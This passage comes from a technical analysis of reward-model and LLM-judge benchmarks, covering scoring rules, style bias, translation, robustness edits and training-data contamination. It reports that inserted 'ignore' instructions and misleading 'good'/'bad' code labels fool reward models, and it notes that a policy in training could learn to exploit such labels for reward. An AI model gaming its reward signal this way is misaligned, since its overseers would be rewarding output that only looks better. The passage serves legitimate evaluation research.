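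Malik and colleagues warn that the safety filters of commercial models may have blocked some requests in the Safety domain. These models may therefore have lost points on items they never judged. Gemini 2.5 Pro has the lowest Safety score of the 21 models, and its filters could be part of the reason.

### What consistency across orders costs

JudgeBench's both-orders rule counts contradictory verdicts as wrong, but it accepts a correct verdict in one order and a tie in the other. Many researchers use a more lenient rule, described in the survey *From Generation to Judgment* (2024), that counts contradictory verdicts as a tie. If that tie earns half a point, a judge that never declares a tie itself scores its average accuracy over the two orders.

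For such a judge, the strict rule lowers the score by half the share of pairs on which it contradicts itself. Two judges from Skywork, which the company calls critics, gave a valid verdict every time and never declared a tie, so their scores under the gentler rule can be worked out exactly:

| Judge | Pairs with contradictory verdicts | Official score | Score with half credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork critic, 8B | 18.9% | 53.4 | 62.9 |
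| Skywork critic, 70B | 18.3% | 57.4 | 66.6 |

Tan and colleagues also tested five conventional reward models, which scored between 59.4 and 64.3 under either rule. The 70B critic ranks below all five under the official rule but above all five with half credit. With the same change, the 8B critic moves from below all five to above three of them, including Skywork's own 8B reward model (62.3).

Half credit is the better rule for comparing judges with conventional reward models, because random guessing then scores 50% for both. It also matches the accuracy a user would expect from running the judge once per pair in a random order. The strict rule is more useful to someone who plans to run both orders and discard contradictory verdicts. Used this way, the 70B critic would leave 18% of pairs undecided and be right on 70% of the rest.

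Some judges would lose far more than nine points. JudgeLM-7B, a judge trained for the task, contradicted itself on 59.7% of JudgeBench pairs. On a different set of 1,120 pairs, *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports that the verdict did not reverse when the order of the responses did 25.3% of the time for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 44.4% for a small Qwen3 model and 76.2% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. In *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026), GPT-4o-mini contradicted itself on 78.7% of the pairs in one dataset of long texts, the highest of these rates. At that rate, a judge can't score above 21.3% under the strict rule, even if all its other verdicts are correct. With half credit for contradictory pairs, it would score between 39% and 61%. Because these rates differ so much, the choice of rule can also change how the judges rank against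 each other.

### Pairs or lists in RMB

RMB's pairwise and best-of-N tests use the same collection of responses. Each best-of-N list has one winner and at least two losers. Zhou and colleagues made 10,067 pairs and 2,109 lists for helpfulness, and 7,064 pairs and 1,677 lists for harmlessness. Scores averaged 17.5% lower on the lists than on the pairs.

For helpfulness, the two tests rank the 19 models in almost the same order (Spearman's rho of 0.93). The top three are identical. GPT-4o drops from fourth on pairs to seventh on lists, and only Skywork's 70B critic moves further, from thirteenth to sixth.

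For harmlessness, rho is only 0.65, but two doubtful entries cause most of the disagreement. In the table by Zhou and colleagues, the 70B critic scores 61.4% on both pairs and lists, and the 8B critic scores 57.8% on both. Every other model scored at least 12 points lower on lists than on pairs, so it looks as if someone copied one number into both columns. With these entries, the 70B critic rises from sixteenth on pairs to fourth on lists, and the 8B critic from eighteenth to seventh. Without the two critics, rho is 0.91. Zhou and colleagues took the critics' relatively good results on lists as a sign of potential. The helpfulness scores partly support this, since the critics lost fewer points there than any other model.

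Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fall is harder to dismiss. On harmlessness, it ranks fourth on pairs (76.4%) but twelfth on lists (51.8%). Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B scores almost the same on pairs (75.9%) but 60.3% on lists. Zhou and colleagues noticed that judges sometimes gave neutral answers about harmful content because of their safety policies. A judge that gives one neutral answer loses credit for one pair in the pairwise test but for a whole list in the list test, which may be why Claude's score dropped so much.

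The lists are probably the better guide for best-of-N sampling, because they resemble that task more closely. For most of these models, the choice between pairs and lists matters less than the choice between helpfulness and harmlessness. Averaged over pairs and lists, Claude beats GPT-4o on helpfulness by 77.2 to 72.7 but loses on harmlessness by 64.1 to 74.8. RMB weights the two goals equally, which puts GPT-4o first overall. Claude would be ahead of GPT-4o if harmlessness counted for less than about 29% of the score.

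Across all 19 models, helpfulness and harmlessness correlate at 0.67 when the two tests for each goal are averaged, so most models that are good at judging one are also good at judging the other. Zhou and colleagues argue that reward models face a trade-off between the two goals, because the top ten models' ranks on them correlate at −0.57. But choosing the top ten can produce a negative correlation, since a model that is weak on one goal needs to be strong on the other to get in. The weights matter mainly near the top.

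### Can several subsets give one ranking?

Social choice theory studies how to combine the rankings of many voters into one. Treat each subset of a benchmark as a voter and each model as a candidate, and the same problems appear. An obvious way to avoid choosing weights is a majority vote, where one model ranks above another if it wins on more subsets. Three judges on RewardBench 2 show why this can fail:

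| Judge | Factuality | Precise instruction following | Math | Safety | Focus | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 82.7 | 41.9 | 74.9 | 89.5 | 86.2 | 83.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.5 | 61.9 | 89.8 | 88.1 | 80.5 | 81.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73.3 | 54.4 | 75.0 | 90.3 | 92.1 | 67.2 |

Opus beats Gemini on four domains out of six, Gemini beats Sonnet on four, and Sonnet beats Opus on four. No ranking can agree with all three majorities. (Sonnet's win over Opus on Math is by 0.1, so this particular cycle is fragile, but nothing in the method prevents a cycle with wider margins.)

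Averaging each model's rank across the domains always produces an order, but the order of two models can depend on which others are in the comparison, even when their own verdicts stay the same. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B win three domains each when only those two are compared, so they tie. When Gemini 2.5 Flash is added, Gemini 2.5 Pro leads with an average rank of 1.83, against 2.00 for the Skywork model. When PGRM is added instead, the Skywork model leads with 1.83, against 2.17 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

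The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that this kind of difficulty is unavoidable. Suppose a rule always combines the subsets' rankings of three or more models into one overall ranking. We would like the rule to place model A above model B whenever every subset does, and to order A and B based only on how each subset orders those two. Arrow showed that the only rules with both properties copy the ranking of a single subset.

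The theorem doesn't apply to averages of scores, because they use more information than ranks. With averages, adding a model can't change the order of two existing models, and no single domain determines the whole ranking. But averaging assumes that a point in one domain is worth as much as a point in another. On RewardBench 2, the 21 models' scores span 31 points in Precise instruction following but only 9 in Safety, so with equal weights, Precise instruction following separates the models much more. Rescaling every domain to the same spread would fix that, but the spread depends on which models are included, so adding a model could again change the order of existing ones.

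Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues (2026) make a different objection to single rankings in *Pluralistic Leaderboards*, which studies leaderboards built from users' votes, such as LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena). In their example, 60% of users rank six models from a (best) to f (worst), and 40% rank them in the opposite order. The usual Bradley–Terry ranking follows the majority, so a user who tries only the top three gets a, b and c, which are the three worst models for 40% of users. The paper proposes a condition called local stability: for every k, no more than 1/k of users should prefer the same outside model to every model in the top k. The ranking in the example fails this condition because 40% of users, more than a third, prefer f to a, b and c. In experiments based on LMArena data, the researchers found that Bradley–Terry rankings can fail it too.

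Their results are about people, but the condition can also be applied to subsets by treating the six domains of RewardBench 2 as six equal groups of users. Gemini 2.5 Pro beats all of the official top three on Math, and Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 beats all of them on Safety. No model outside the top three beats all of them on more than one of the six domains, which is below the limit of a third. So the official top three is a reasonable shortlist even for users who care about different domains, although someone who mainly needs math can find a better model further down the ranking.

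The best argument for a single published average is that it fixes the weights in advance. If developers could choose their own weights after seeing the scores, many of them could find a rule that improved their model's position. An average also smooths out some of the noise in small subsets. But few users want exactly the mixture of tasks that the designers chose. A benchmark can publish the subset scores next to the average so that users can apply their own weights.

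Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the leader on RewardBench 2, scores higher than nine of the other 20 models in every domain, so no weighting of the domains could put any of those nine ahead of it. Gemini 2.5 Pro scores higher than the leader only in Math, and would overtake it if Math counted for about half of the total and the other five domains shared the rest equally.

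## Experiments that change the test items

A new scoring rule can reorder a leaderboard, but it can't show how much the ranking depends on the test items. To measure that, researchers change one feature of a benchmark's prompts or responses and run the same models again. If the change doesn't affect which response is better, a reward model that judges quality should prefer the same response as before. If the ranking changes anyway, the altered feature is the likely cause.

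### Style

RM-Bench varies the style of a response while keeping its correctness fixed. GPT-4o tends to write detailed, formatted answers, so Liu and colleagues used those as the first version. They had GPT-4o strip the formatting to make a second version, then summarise the second to make a third. In the chat part of the benchmark, the average correct response has 423 tokens (words or parts of words) with formatting, 351 without it, and 40 when summarised.

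Style favours the correct response in the Easy comparisons and the wrong response in the Hard ones. In the Normal ones, both responses have the same style.

| Model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Easy minus Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | 88.9 | 71.9 | 42.1 | 46.8 |
| InternLM2-20B-reward | 79.4 | 74.2 | 62.8 | 16.6 |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5 | 67.6 | 69.4 | −11.9 |
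| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 97.0 | 95.0 | 86.5 | 10.5 |

The first two models change places between Easy and Hard, and a simple model accounts for most of this. Suppose that being correct raises a response's score by q, that a more elaborate style raises it by s, and that the difference between two scores also contains normally distributed noise. Measured in units of that noise, the three accuracies are

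Easy = Φ(q + s), Normal = Φ(q), Hard = Φ(q − s),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. The Normal scores give a q of 0.58 for the Skywork model and 0.65 for InternLM2. The other two scores give an s of about 0.7 for the Skywork model and 0.25 for InternLM2. So the two models are almost equally good at telling right from wrong, and they change places mainly because the Skywork model has a much stronger preference for elaborate answers.

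A larger s raises Easy and lowers Hard, so models with a similar q should rank in opposite orders on the two. Among the top 20 models in the table by Liu and colleagues, Spearman's rho between Easy and Hard is −0.81, and SOLAR is last on Easy and first on Hard. Selection accounts for part of this correlation, because the table shows only the models with the best averages, and a model with a low Easy score needs a high Hard score to be included. A larger q raises both scores. Among the eight Skywork-Reward-V2 models, rho between Easy and Hard is 0.83.

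The first, second and fourth rows of the table come from tests that Liu and colleagues ran at Skywork. The RM-Bench team had measured InternLM2 at 82.6 on Easy and 50.7 on Hard. That Hard score is 12 points lower than Skywork's, for what should be the same model and items. The reversal appears in both sets of numbers, but a 12-point difference between two runs is larger than many of the gaps between models, so it is risky to compare a model from one team's table with a model from the other's.

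Some "wrong" choices on Hard may also be defensible. In the chat part, a correct answer of 40 tokens may be paired with a 489-token answer that is mostly accurate but contains a planted error, and some users would prefer the longer one. This objection is weaker for maths and code, where a wrong solution is of little use however well it is presented, and the results were worse there. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B had the best average in the original RM-Bench table, yet on the Hard comparisons it picked the correct response only 28.4% of the time in maths and 30.7% in code.

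### Edits that shouldn't matter

*reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) applies 28 different edits to RewardBench items. Some preserve the meaning of the text, such as paraphrasing it or putting spaces around punctuation. Others preserve only which response is better. For example, putting quotation marks around both responses makes both look worse but gives no reason to change their ranking. Another edit adds the comment "# bad" after each line of a correct program, which doesn't stop the program from working.

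They tested seven conventional reward models and three judges from the top of the RewardBench leaderboard in December 2024. The table shows accuracy before and after six of the edits for four of these models. Each model's starting score varies between edits because most edits apply to only some items.

| Edit | Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | InternLM2-20B-reward | Skywork critic, 70B (judge) |
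|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add a random Twitter handle | 92 → 90 | 88 → 90 | 89 → 88 | 93 → 93 |
| Delete a letter from 30% of words | 91 → 88 | 85 → 85 | 88 → 82 | 92 → 90 |
| Paraphrase prompt and responses | 91 → 75 | 85 → 73 | 88 → 80 | 92 → 82 |
| Put the chosen response before the prompt, with an instruction to ignore it | 91 → 82 | 87 → 44 | 92 → 83 | 95 → 81 |
| Label correct code "bad" and wrong code "good" | 93 → 22 | 86 → 15 | 96 → 56 | 99 → 42 |
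| Swap the answer formats in maths | 95 → 73 | 98 → 91 | 94 → 95 | 97 → 83 |

The largest drops are on code, but few users would label their code this way. A policy in training might learn to, if doing so raised its reward. The paraphrases matter more, because a reward model will constantly score the same content in different words. Some of the 8 to 16 points lost there may come from flaws in the paraphrases. Llama-3-70B-Instruct wrote them, and it could have blurred the difference between two responses or lost wording that the prompt depended on. Wu and colleagues checked only a small sample by hand. Damaged items would affect every model, though, so they better explain the 8 points that all four models lost than the difference between 8 and 16.

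The order changed too. For 18 of the 28 edits, the conventional reward model that scored highest before the edit no longer did so afterwards. The leader was often ahead by only about a point before the edit, so a small drop could change which model came first. Adding a Twitter handle lowered Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 from 92% to 90%, which put it behind GRM-Llama3.2-3B, which stayed at 91%. Prompts that began with the chosen response changed the order more. GRM-Llama3-8B, which started level with InternLM2 at 92%, dropped to 58%, and URM dropped below all the other models.

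Two of the seven models have suspiciously low starting scores. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 got 79% on the unedited items, although its published RewardBench score is 94.3. Wu and colleagues averaged the subsets differently, but that is unlikely to explain a 15-point gap. QRM-Llama3.1-8B started at 71% and rose to 83% when they appended meaningless phrases such as "and true is true". Meaningless phrases shouldn't make a reward model more accurate, so there may have been a problem with how they ran it. Rank changes that involve either model deserve less weight.

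A second experiment in *reWordBench* avoids this problem, because Wu and colleagues trained the models themselves. All three started from the same language model and the same preference data. The first had ordinary training, in which the model learns to predict the score s that people gave to a response y. The second also had paraphrases of the responses as extra training data. The third had a penalty for scoring a response and its paraphrase differently:

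loss = (R(y) − s)² + 10 × (R(y) − R(paraphrase of y))²,

where R is the reward model's score.

| RewardBench section | Ordinary training | Paraphrases as extra data | Paraphrase penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6 → 78.3 | 93.0 → 80.8 | 90.5 → 82.6 |
| Chat Hard | 70.6 → 54.1 | 67.5 → 54.6 | 66.4 → 57.7 |
| Reasoning | 86.6 → 65.9 | 85.2 → 67.0 | 84.9 → 69.1 |
| Safety | 84.6 → 75.3 | 79.8 → 72.6 | 78.9 → 73.1 |

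On the original items, the model with ordinary training ranks first in every section and the model trained with the penalty ranks last. After the edits, the order reverses completely in every section except Safety. Some of the margins are small, but the same reversal in three sections is unlikely to be luck. The edited items also seem to better predict how well the models work in practice. Wu and colleagues had the ordinary and penalty-trained models each pick the best of 64 responses, and Llama-3-70B-Instruct preferred the penalty-trained model's picks more often.

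A good reward model should also change its scores when an edit matters. *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) removed the question from maths problems and had reward models score the solutions alone. The order of the solutions barely changed. A 1.5B reward model choosing among 16 solutions averaged 66.5% accuracy on four maths benchmarks with the question and 66.1% without it. The model that wrote the solutions got 64.4% without any selection. Replacing the numbers in the question with random ones changed the scores more than deleting the question did. The reward model was probably checking whether the solution was consistent, which is possible without the question because a typical solution repeats enough of it. Such a model could do well on ordinary maths items and still fail to detect that a sound solution answers the wrong problem.

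### The boxed answers in RewardBench

The last edit in the larger table above exposes a flaw in RewardBench. In its maths pairs, every chosen response puts the final answer in a LaTeX box, and every rejected response puts it under the heading "Answer". A reward model could therefore get all of these pairs right from the formatting alone.

Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats without changing the solutions. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 fell from 95% to 73%, while InternLM2 went from 94% to 95% and so evidently doesn't depend on the box. Among the seven conventional models, the Skywork model dropped from second to fifth on maths and InternLM2 rose from third to first. Raw scores also moved in the expected direction, with many correct solutions scoring lower after the box was removed and many wrong ones scoring higher after it was added.

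Swapping the formats is enough to affect the overall leaderboard. RewardBench averages four sections equally, and maths makes up half of the Reasoning section, so it counts for an eighth of the total. The Skywork model leads InternLM2 by 93.1 to 90.2. The swap would lower its maths score by 22 or 23 points and its overall score by nearly 3, which is about the size of its lead.

That calculation is a little unfair to the Skywork model, because the swapped version rewards the opposite bias. A neutral test would give both solutions the same format, and the Skywork model would probably score between 73% and 95% on maths. At the midpoint, it would still lead InternLM2 overall, but by about half as much.

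The flaw doesn't show that anyone exploited it on purpose. Boxed answers are common in maths training data, and correct solutions may have boxes more often than wrong ones do, so a reward model can learn to associate boxes with correctness during ordinary training. A similar change to JudgeBench's answer template provides better evidence on the separate question of whether developers fitted their models to particular benchmarks.

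### Translation

*M-RewardBench* (Gureja, Miranda and colleagues, 2024) used Google Translate to put RewardBench into 23 languages, after removing items that depend on English, such as a request for words that rhyme with "moon". This left about 2,870 pairs per language. The paper tested judges, conventional reward models, and language models trained by direct preference optimization (DPO), whose probabilities for a response can serve as a reward.

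Most of the ranking carried over, with a Spearman's rho of 0.89 between the English scores and the average over the other languages. Translation tended to move judges up the ranking because they lost 3 points on average, while the conventional reward models and the DPO models each lost more than 8.

The average over languages hides bigger changes between individual languages. Gemma 2 9B, used as a judge, and URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B have nearly the same average (76.6 and 76.2), but each beats the other in 11 of the 22 language columns in the full results.

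| Model | Average | Portuguese | Vietnamese | Chinese | Hindi | Hebrew |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B (judge) | 76.6 | 77.8 | 76.8 | 75.3 | 76.8 | 75.0 |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 76.2 | 79.4 | 79.7 | 79.0 | 72.9 | 64.0 |
| Command R+ (judge) | 68.7 | 70.8 | 68.7 | 70.4 | 66.4 | 68.2 |
| Tülu 2.5 13B RM | 66.9 | 75.2 | 64.1 | 65.7 | 56.3 | 57.2 |

With this many pairs, each score has a standard error of less than one point, so an 11-point gap in Hebrew can't be due to chance. Tülu 2.5 13B RM ranks seventh of the 23 models in Portuguese and nineteenth in Hebrew. Across all 23 models, rho between the two languages is about 0.75.

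It seems more likely that URM and Tülu are weak in Hebrew than that bad translations explain their Hebrew results. Translation quality does affect scores, which fell by 1 to 3 points when Gureja and colleagues switched to a weaker translation system. But all the models were given the same Hebrew text, and GPT-4 Turbo scored 82.4 on it, close to its average of 83.5. That would be difficult if the translation had ruined many of the items. After the team had filtered the items and corrected some labels, native speakers also agreed with the labels on 94.2% of a sample in Hindi, 95.3% in Indonesian and 98.0% in Spanish.

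A model's accuracy can stay almost the same after translation even when its verdicts change, because it may get some pairs wrong that it got right in English and get about as many others right that it got wrong. Gemma 2 9B has a higher average than Llama 3 70B, but Llama's verdicts on individual translated items matched its English verdicts more often than Gemma's did.

### Picking the items that divide the models

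The Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competition, introduced by Luo and colleagues in January 2026, goes further than editing a benchmark by selecting test items based on disagreements between the reward models. The leader of RewardBench 2 came last in this competition. Whether this is a concern depends on how the method selects those items.

The prompts came from six test sets, including GSM8K for maths, HumanEval for code and AlpacaEval for chat. A language model rewrote them into harder variants, in case the reward models had seen the originals in training. With 1,000 prompts and five responses to each, there are 10,000 possible pairs. In the standard setting, a match between two reward models uses only the ten on which they disagree most, or the top 0.1%. For reward models A and B and responses 1 and 2, the disagreement is

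D = | [A(1) − A(2)] − [B(1) − B(2)] |,

where each model's scores run from 0 to 1 after rescaling.

In one published example, the prompt is about what would happen if a single lemming jumped off a cliff. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B scored the shorter of two answers 0.907 and the longer 0.319, a difference of 0.588. ArmoRM-Llama3-8B-v0.1 scored them 0.596 and 0.745, a difference of −0.149. D is therefore 0.737. Claude Sonnet 4 chose the longer answer, so ArmoRM received the point.

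Scores in the final Bradley–Terry ranking range from −1.059 to 2.488. This gap of 3.547 implies that the top model would win 97% of its disagreements with the bottom one (1 / (1 + exp(−3.547))).

| Model | Competition rank | Agreement with Claude | RewardBench 2 | RM-Bench, Easy minus Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 1 | 91.6% | 75.8 | 46.8 (v0.2) |
| QRM-Gemma-2-27B | 2 | 74.8% | 76.7 | – |
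| Reward-Model-Mistral-7B-instruct-unified | 3 | 65.3% | – | 51.8 |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 4 | 49.9% | 73.9 | 31.0 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B-v0.1 | 5 | 48.3% | 66.5 | 24.6 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 6 | 44.1% | 73.1 | 42.4 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 7 | 37.6% | 78.2 | 21.8 |
| Reward-Model-Deberta-v3-large-v2 | 8 | 36.7% | – | – |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.2-3B | 9 | 26.0% | 74.7 | 23.7 |
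| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 10 | 24.9% | 84.1 | 10.5 |

The rank correlation of −0.29 between the competition and RewardBench 2 is negative only because of the three Skywork-Reward-V2 models. Among the other five models with RewardBench 2 scores, it is 0.80, though five models are too few to establish that the two methods agree. The three V2 models share their training data, so their results are closer to one surprising result than to three independent ones.

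The rescaling is a weak point in the method because it depends on only two of a model's 5,000 scores, the highest and the lowest. If a reward model's scores ranged from −10 to 10, a gap of 10 points between two responses would become 0.5 after rescaling. If one unusual response scored 90, the same gap would become 0.1. Most of the model's rescaled gaps would then be small, and the method would fill the model's matches with the pairs its opponent scored furthest apart.

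The ranking was stable over five runs, so a single extreme score, which would affect only one run, is unlikely to be the cause. A reward model that regularly produces a few extreme scores could still be the cause, since they would distort every run. A simple check would be to use each response's rank among all of a model's scores instead of the range.

The choice of pairs is harder to judge. When Luo and colleagues chose pairs at random instead, the rankings varied much more between runs. They consider the greater stability an advantage of their method, and the method is more efficient, because two models often give the same verdict on a random pair, which then doesn't help show which is better. But a ranking based on pairs where models disagree can be stable without reflecting how they compare on typical pairs. Two reward models that agree on 95% of pairs could finish far apart because of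 the other 5%.

Looking at extremes is reasonable because a reward model's worst mistakes can do more harm than their frequency suggests. Training pushes a policy towards responses that earn a high reward, so it is likely to end up producing the ones its reward model overrates. However, the competition selects for disagreement with another reward model, which does not necessarily identify overrated responses.

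The extremes may also be milder than the standard setting of ten pairs per match implies. In that setting, each model would take part in 90 comparisons, which can't produce the published figure of 24.9% (22 correct is 24.4%, and 23 is 25.6%). All ten published percentages are possible with 900 comparisons, and Luo and colleagues mention a set of 4,500 judged pairs, or 100 per match, so the table probably uses those. The number of pairs makes little difference to the order, since they found that even five per match gave nearly the same ranking as 100.

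Claude's taste is a bigger concern. The prompt lists accuracy, relevance, clarity, conciseness, depth, logic and practicality as criteria, and calls for a balance between information and readability. It doesn't specify how much each should count, so Claude has to decide, for example, whether a short answer is better than a thorough one. Claude's choice doesn't depend on a factual error in any of the five published examples. In one, both responses debunk the myth that lemmings commit mass suicide. In another, both pick the same option in a multiple-choice question, and Claude prefers the response with the clearer layout.

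Luo and colleagues answer this concern by comparing judges. Claude agreed with Gemini 2.5 Pro on 95.0% of the 200 pairs they checked and with GLM-4-Plus on 96.0%, about as often as it agreed with the human majority. So the verdicts aren't peculiar to Claude, and on these pairs the V2 models often disagree with people as well. But the judges may share a preference for fuller answers, so their agreement doesn't show that the V2 models are worse at recognising correct answers.

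Style seems closely related to the result. The last column of the table shows how much each model's accuracy on RM-Bench depends on whether the correct response has the more elaborate style. For the eight models with a figure, rho between this gap and the competition ranking is 0.88, so models that favor elaborate answers more strongly tend to rank higher. This may be because a model with a strong preference for elaborate answers and one without it disagree most sharply about pairs that differ in style. If the judge usually picks the more elaborate answer, the model with that preference wins.

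This pattern comes from comparing eight models, not from an experiment. The RM-Bench figures come from two teams, and the top model's figure is for a slightly later version. The V2 models are also newer and differ from the others in more than sensitivity to style. An easy test of the explanation would be to rerun the competition using only pairs of similar length and formatting and see whether the V2 models stay at the bottom.

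Luo and colleagues also trained a reward model on the 4,500 verdicts and report that its RewardBench 2 score rose from 56.8 to 59.9. However, the six domain scores they list for the trained model average 58.0, so the gain is 1.2 points, and nearly all of it comes from Ties. Math improved by 4.5 points, but Focus fell by 5.4. Claude's verdicts therefore don't conflict outright with RewardBench 2, despite the rho of −0.29, but a reward model trained on them learns little of what the benchmark measures.

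## Evidence that developers fit the benchmarks

Comparing a model's training data with the test items can reveal copied items, including those that got in by accident because prompts circulate among public datasets. This comparison can't show that a developer used benchmark scores to choose the training data, settings or final version of a model, or tried many variants and published only the best.

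The choice of training data alone can change how reward models rank. Liu and colleagues at Skywork used the same method to train one reward model on each of 39 public preference datasets. The model trained on a dataset of Chatbot Arena votes had the highest score on PPE Preference, 69.4, but scored only 74.5 on RewardBench. PPE Preference's labels also come from Arena votes. The model trained on Infinity-Preference had the highest RewardBench score, 88.1, but scored 62.8 on PPE Preference. Training on Arena votes to predict Arena votes is legitimate, but the resulting score can mislead readers who take it as a measure of general quality.

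### The overlap between Skywork's data and RewardBench

In September 2024, Skywork released about 80,000 preference pairs and two reward models trained on them. The larger model, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, took first place on RewardBench with a score of 93.8. While Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) were writing *Skywork-Reward*, the RewardBench team told them that about 5,000 of their training prompts might overlap with the benchmark.

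The overlapping prompts came from Magpie Ultra, a dataset that Llama 3.1 405B generated. The makers of such datasets give a language model only the text that comes before a user's question and have it generate the question. The RewardBench team suspected that Llama had been trained on the overlapping prompts and was reproducing them. This is plausible because some of RewardBench's sources contain prompts derived from Alpaca, a widely used training set.

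Skywork measured the overlap with a script from the RewardBench team that searches for sequences of 7 to 13 words shared by a training prompt and a benchmark prompt. Skywork then removed the matching pairs from Magpie Ultra and called the result v0.2.

| Dataset | Training prompts with a match | RewardBench prompts with a match |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork's data, v0.1 | 5,402 | 673 |
| Skywork's data, v0.2 | 445 | 460 |
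| Preference 700K | 15,349 | 800 |
| Nectar | 2,394 | 381 |

The cleaning removed 92% of the matching training prompts, but the number of RewardBench prompts with a match fell by only 32%. Some of the remaining matches are probably harmless, since unrelated prompts can share seven words. The last two rows cover older public datasets that other developers had used to train their reward models, so Skywork was not unusual.

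Skywork retrained both models on v0.2, and their RewardBench scores went up. The table also includes the scores Skywork published the following year for these models on newer benchmarks.

| Model | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 | RM-Bench | Average of six newer benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, original data | 92.5 | 73.1 | 71.8 | 66.4 |
| 8B, cleaned data | 93.1 | 71.8 | 64.7 | 65.1 |
| 27B, original data | 93.8 | 75.8 | 68.5 | 66.6 |
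| 27B, cleaned data | 94.3 | 75.3 | 67.6 | 67.4 |

The overlap therefore doesn't seem to explain Skywork's first place, probably in part because only the prompts overlapped. Llama generated the responses in Magpie Ultra and another reward model, ArmoRM, labelled them, so the training pairs didn't show which of RewardBench's responses was chosen.

These results don't show that removing contamination improves reward models. On the newer benchmarks, the cleaned 27B model does better than the original, but the cleaned 8B model does worse. Each row comes from only one training run, and Skywork used a validation set to decide when to stop the retraining, which may have changed the scores. The matches left in v0.2 are less of a concern, because Skywork also tried removing all of them and got almost the same results.

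The retraining also can't rule out selection by benchmark score. In the same paper, Liu and colleagues compared eight loss functions by their RewardBench scores. They then filtered the data further and raised the 27B model's score to 96.8. They decided not to release that version yet, partly because they couldn't tell whether the higher score reflected overfitting or a better reward model.

### Shared data at the top of RewardBench

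By the time of the V2 paper, 16 of the top 20 models on RewardBench were built on the same base model, directly or indirectly, or trained on very similar data. Liu and colleagues, whose own 2024 Skywork models and data were the common source, took this as a sign that progress had stalled. The top 20 are also far from 20 independent successes, because if Skywork's data happen to suit RewardBench, most of them share the advantage. Other developers probably chose the data because models trained on it ranked so high, so a whole field can select by benchmark score without any one team intending to.

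The scores still carried some information despite the shared data. INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B, which also used Skywork's dataset, was the best conventional reward model on most of the newer benchmarks before V2. The smaller refinements look more doubtful. LDL-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.1, a variant with a different training method, beats Skywork's cleaned 27B model 95.0 to 94.3 on RewardBench but trails it 67.0 to 67.4 on the six newer benchmarks.

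The two versions of RewardBench agree less closely on outside developers' models, which Malik and colleagues saw as another possible sign of fitting ("metric capture"). As the comparison across benchmarks showed, the range of models compared could explain much of this. Fitting should also shift scores in one direction, so that a model fitted to RewardBench does worse on RewardBench 2 than other models with the same RewardBench score. In Skywork's results, the clearest case of this pattern is InternLM2-20B-reward, which scores about the same as ArmoRM on RewardBench (90.2 to 90.4) but 10 points lower on RewardBench 2. InternLM2 was trained on its developer's own closed data. The models related to Skywork's that score at least 92 on RewardBench all score above 70 on RewardBench 2.

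That is only partly reassuring, because RewardBench 2 may reward some of the same traits. Malik and colleagues modelled its Focus domain on LLMBar, one of RewardBench's sources. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 92.3 on Focus when they trained it on Skywork's data and 76.2 when they trained it on Ai2's own Tülu data. On Factuality, it scored 62.5 with Skywork's data and 75.4 with Tülu's. Skywork's data are evidently good for some skills and poor for others, so their effect on a model's overall score depends on the benchmark's mix of domains.

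### The JudgeBench template test

Skywork trained seven of its eight V2 models only on 26 million curated pairs. For the eighth, an experimental model called Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B-40M, it added pairs it had previously discarded, with their chosen and rejected labels swapped. This model beat every earlier reward model on all seven benchmarks. Wang found this too good to be true and offered three explanations in *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead* (July 2025): Skywork might have selected data that suited the benchmarks, the data might contain test items, or the base model might have seen related material.

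With the same preference data, the V2 model built on Llama 3.1 8B beats the one built on Qwen3 8B by 10.2 points on RM-Bench and 6.6 on JudgeBench. Wang reported gaps of 13.4 and 10 points, supposedly for the same data, but used the 40M version of the Llama model, which had extra data. Llama's lead is still surprising because it is the older base model, but it is weaker evidence of benchmark fitting than Wang thought.

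Skywork had not released the V2 data, so Wang looked for signs of fitting in the models' behaviour. The knowledge part of JudgeBench has 154 multiple-choice items. Each prompt ends by asking for the answer letter five times, as in KKKKK. Wang deleted this instruction from the prompts and the five-letter strings from the responses. The responses should still have contained a single answer letter, so a model that judged their content should have scored about the same as before. Wang ran five Skywork models on both versions. The last three columns of the table convert the percentages to items.

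| Model | Original | Edited | Correct before | Correct after | Net loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V2, Llama 3.1 8B, 40M | 80.5 | 66.9 | 124 | 103 | 21 |
| V2, Llama 3.1 8B | 74.7 | 70.1 | 115 | 108 | 7 |
| V2, Qwen3 8B | 69.5 | 63.6 | 107 | 98 | 9 |
| 2024 model, Llama 3.1 8B, v0.1 | 58.5 | 53.0 | 90 | 82 | 8 |
| 2024 model, Llama 3.1 8B, v0.2 | 59.7 | 53.9 | 92 | 83 | 9 |

(No whole number of items gives exactly 53.0%, but 82 comes closest.)

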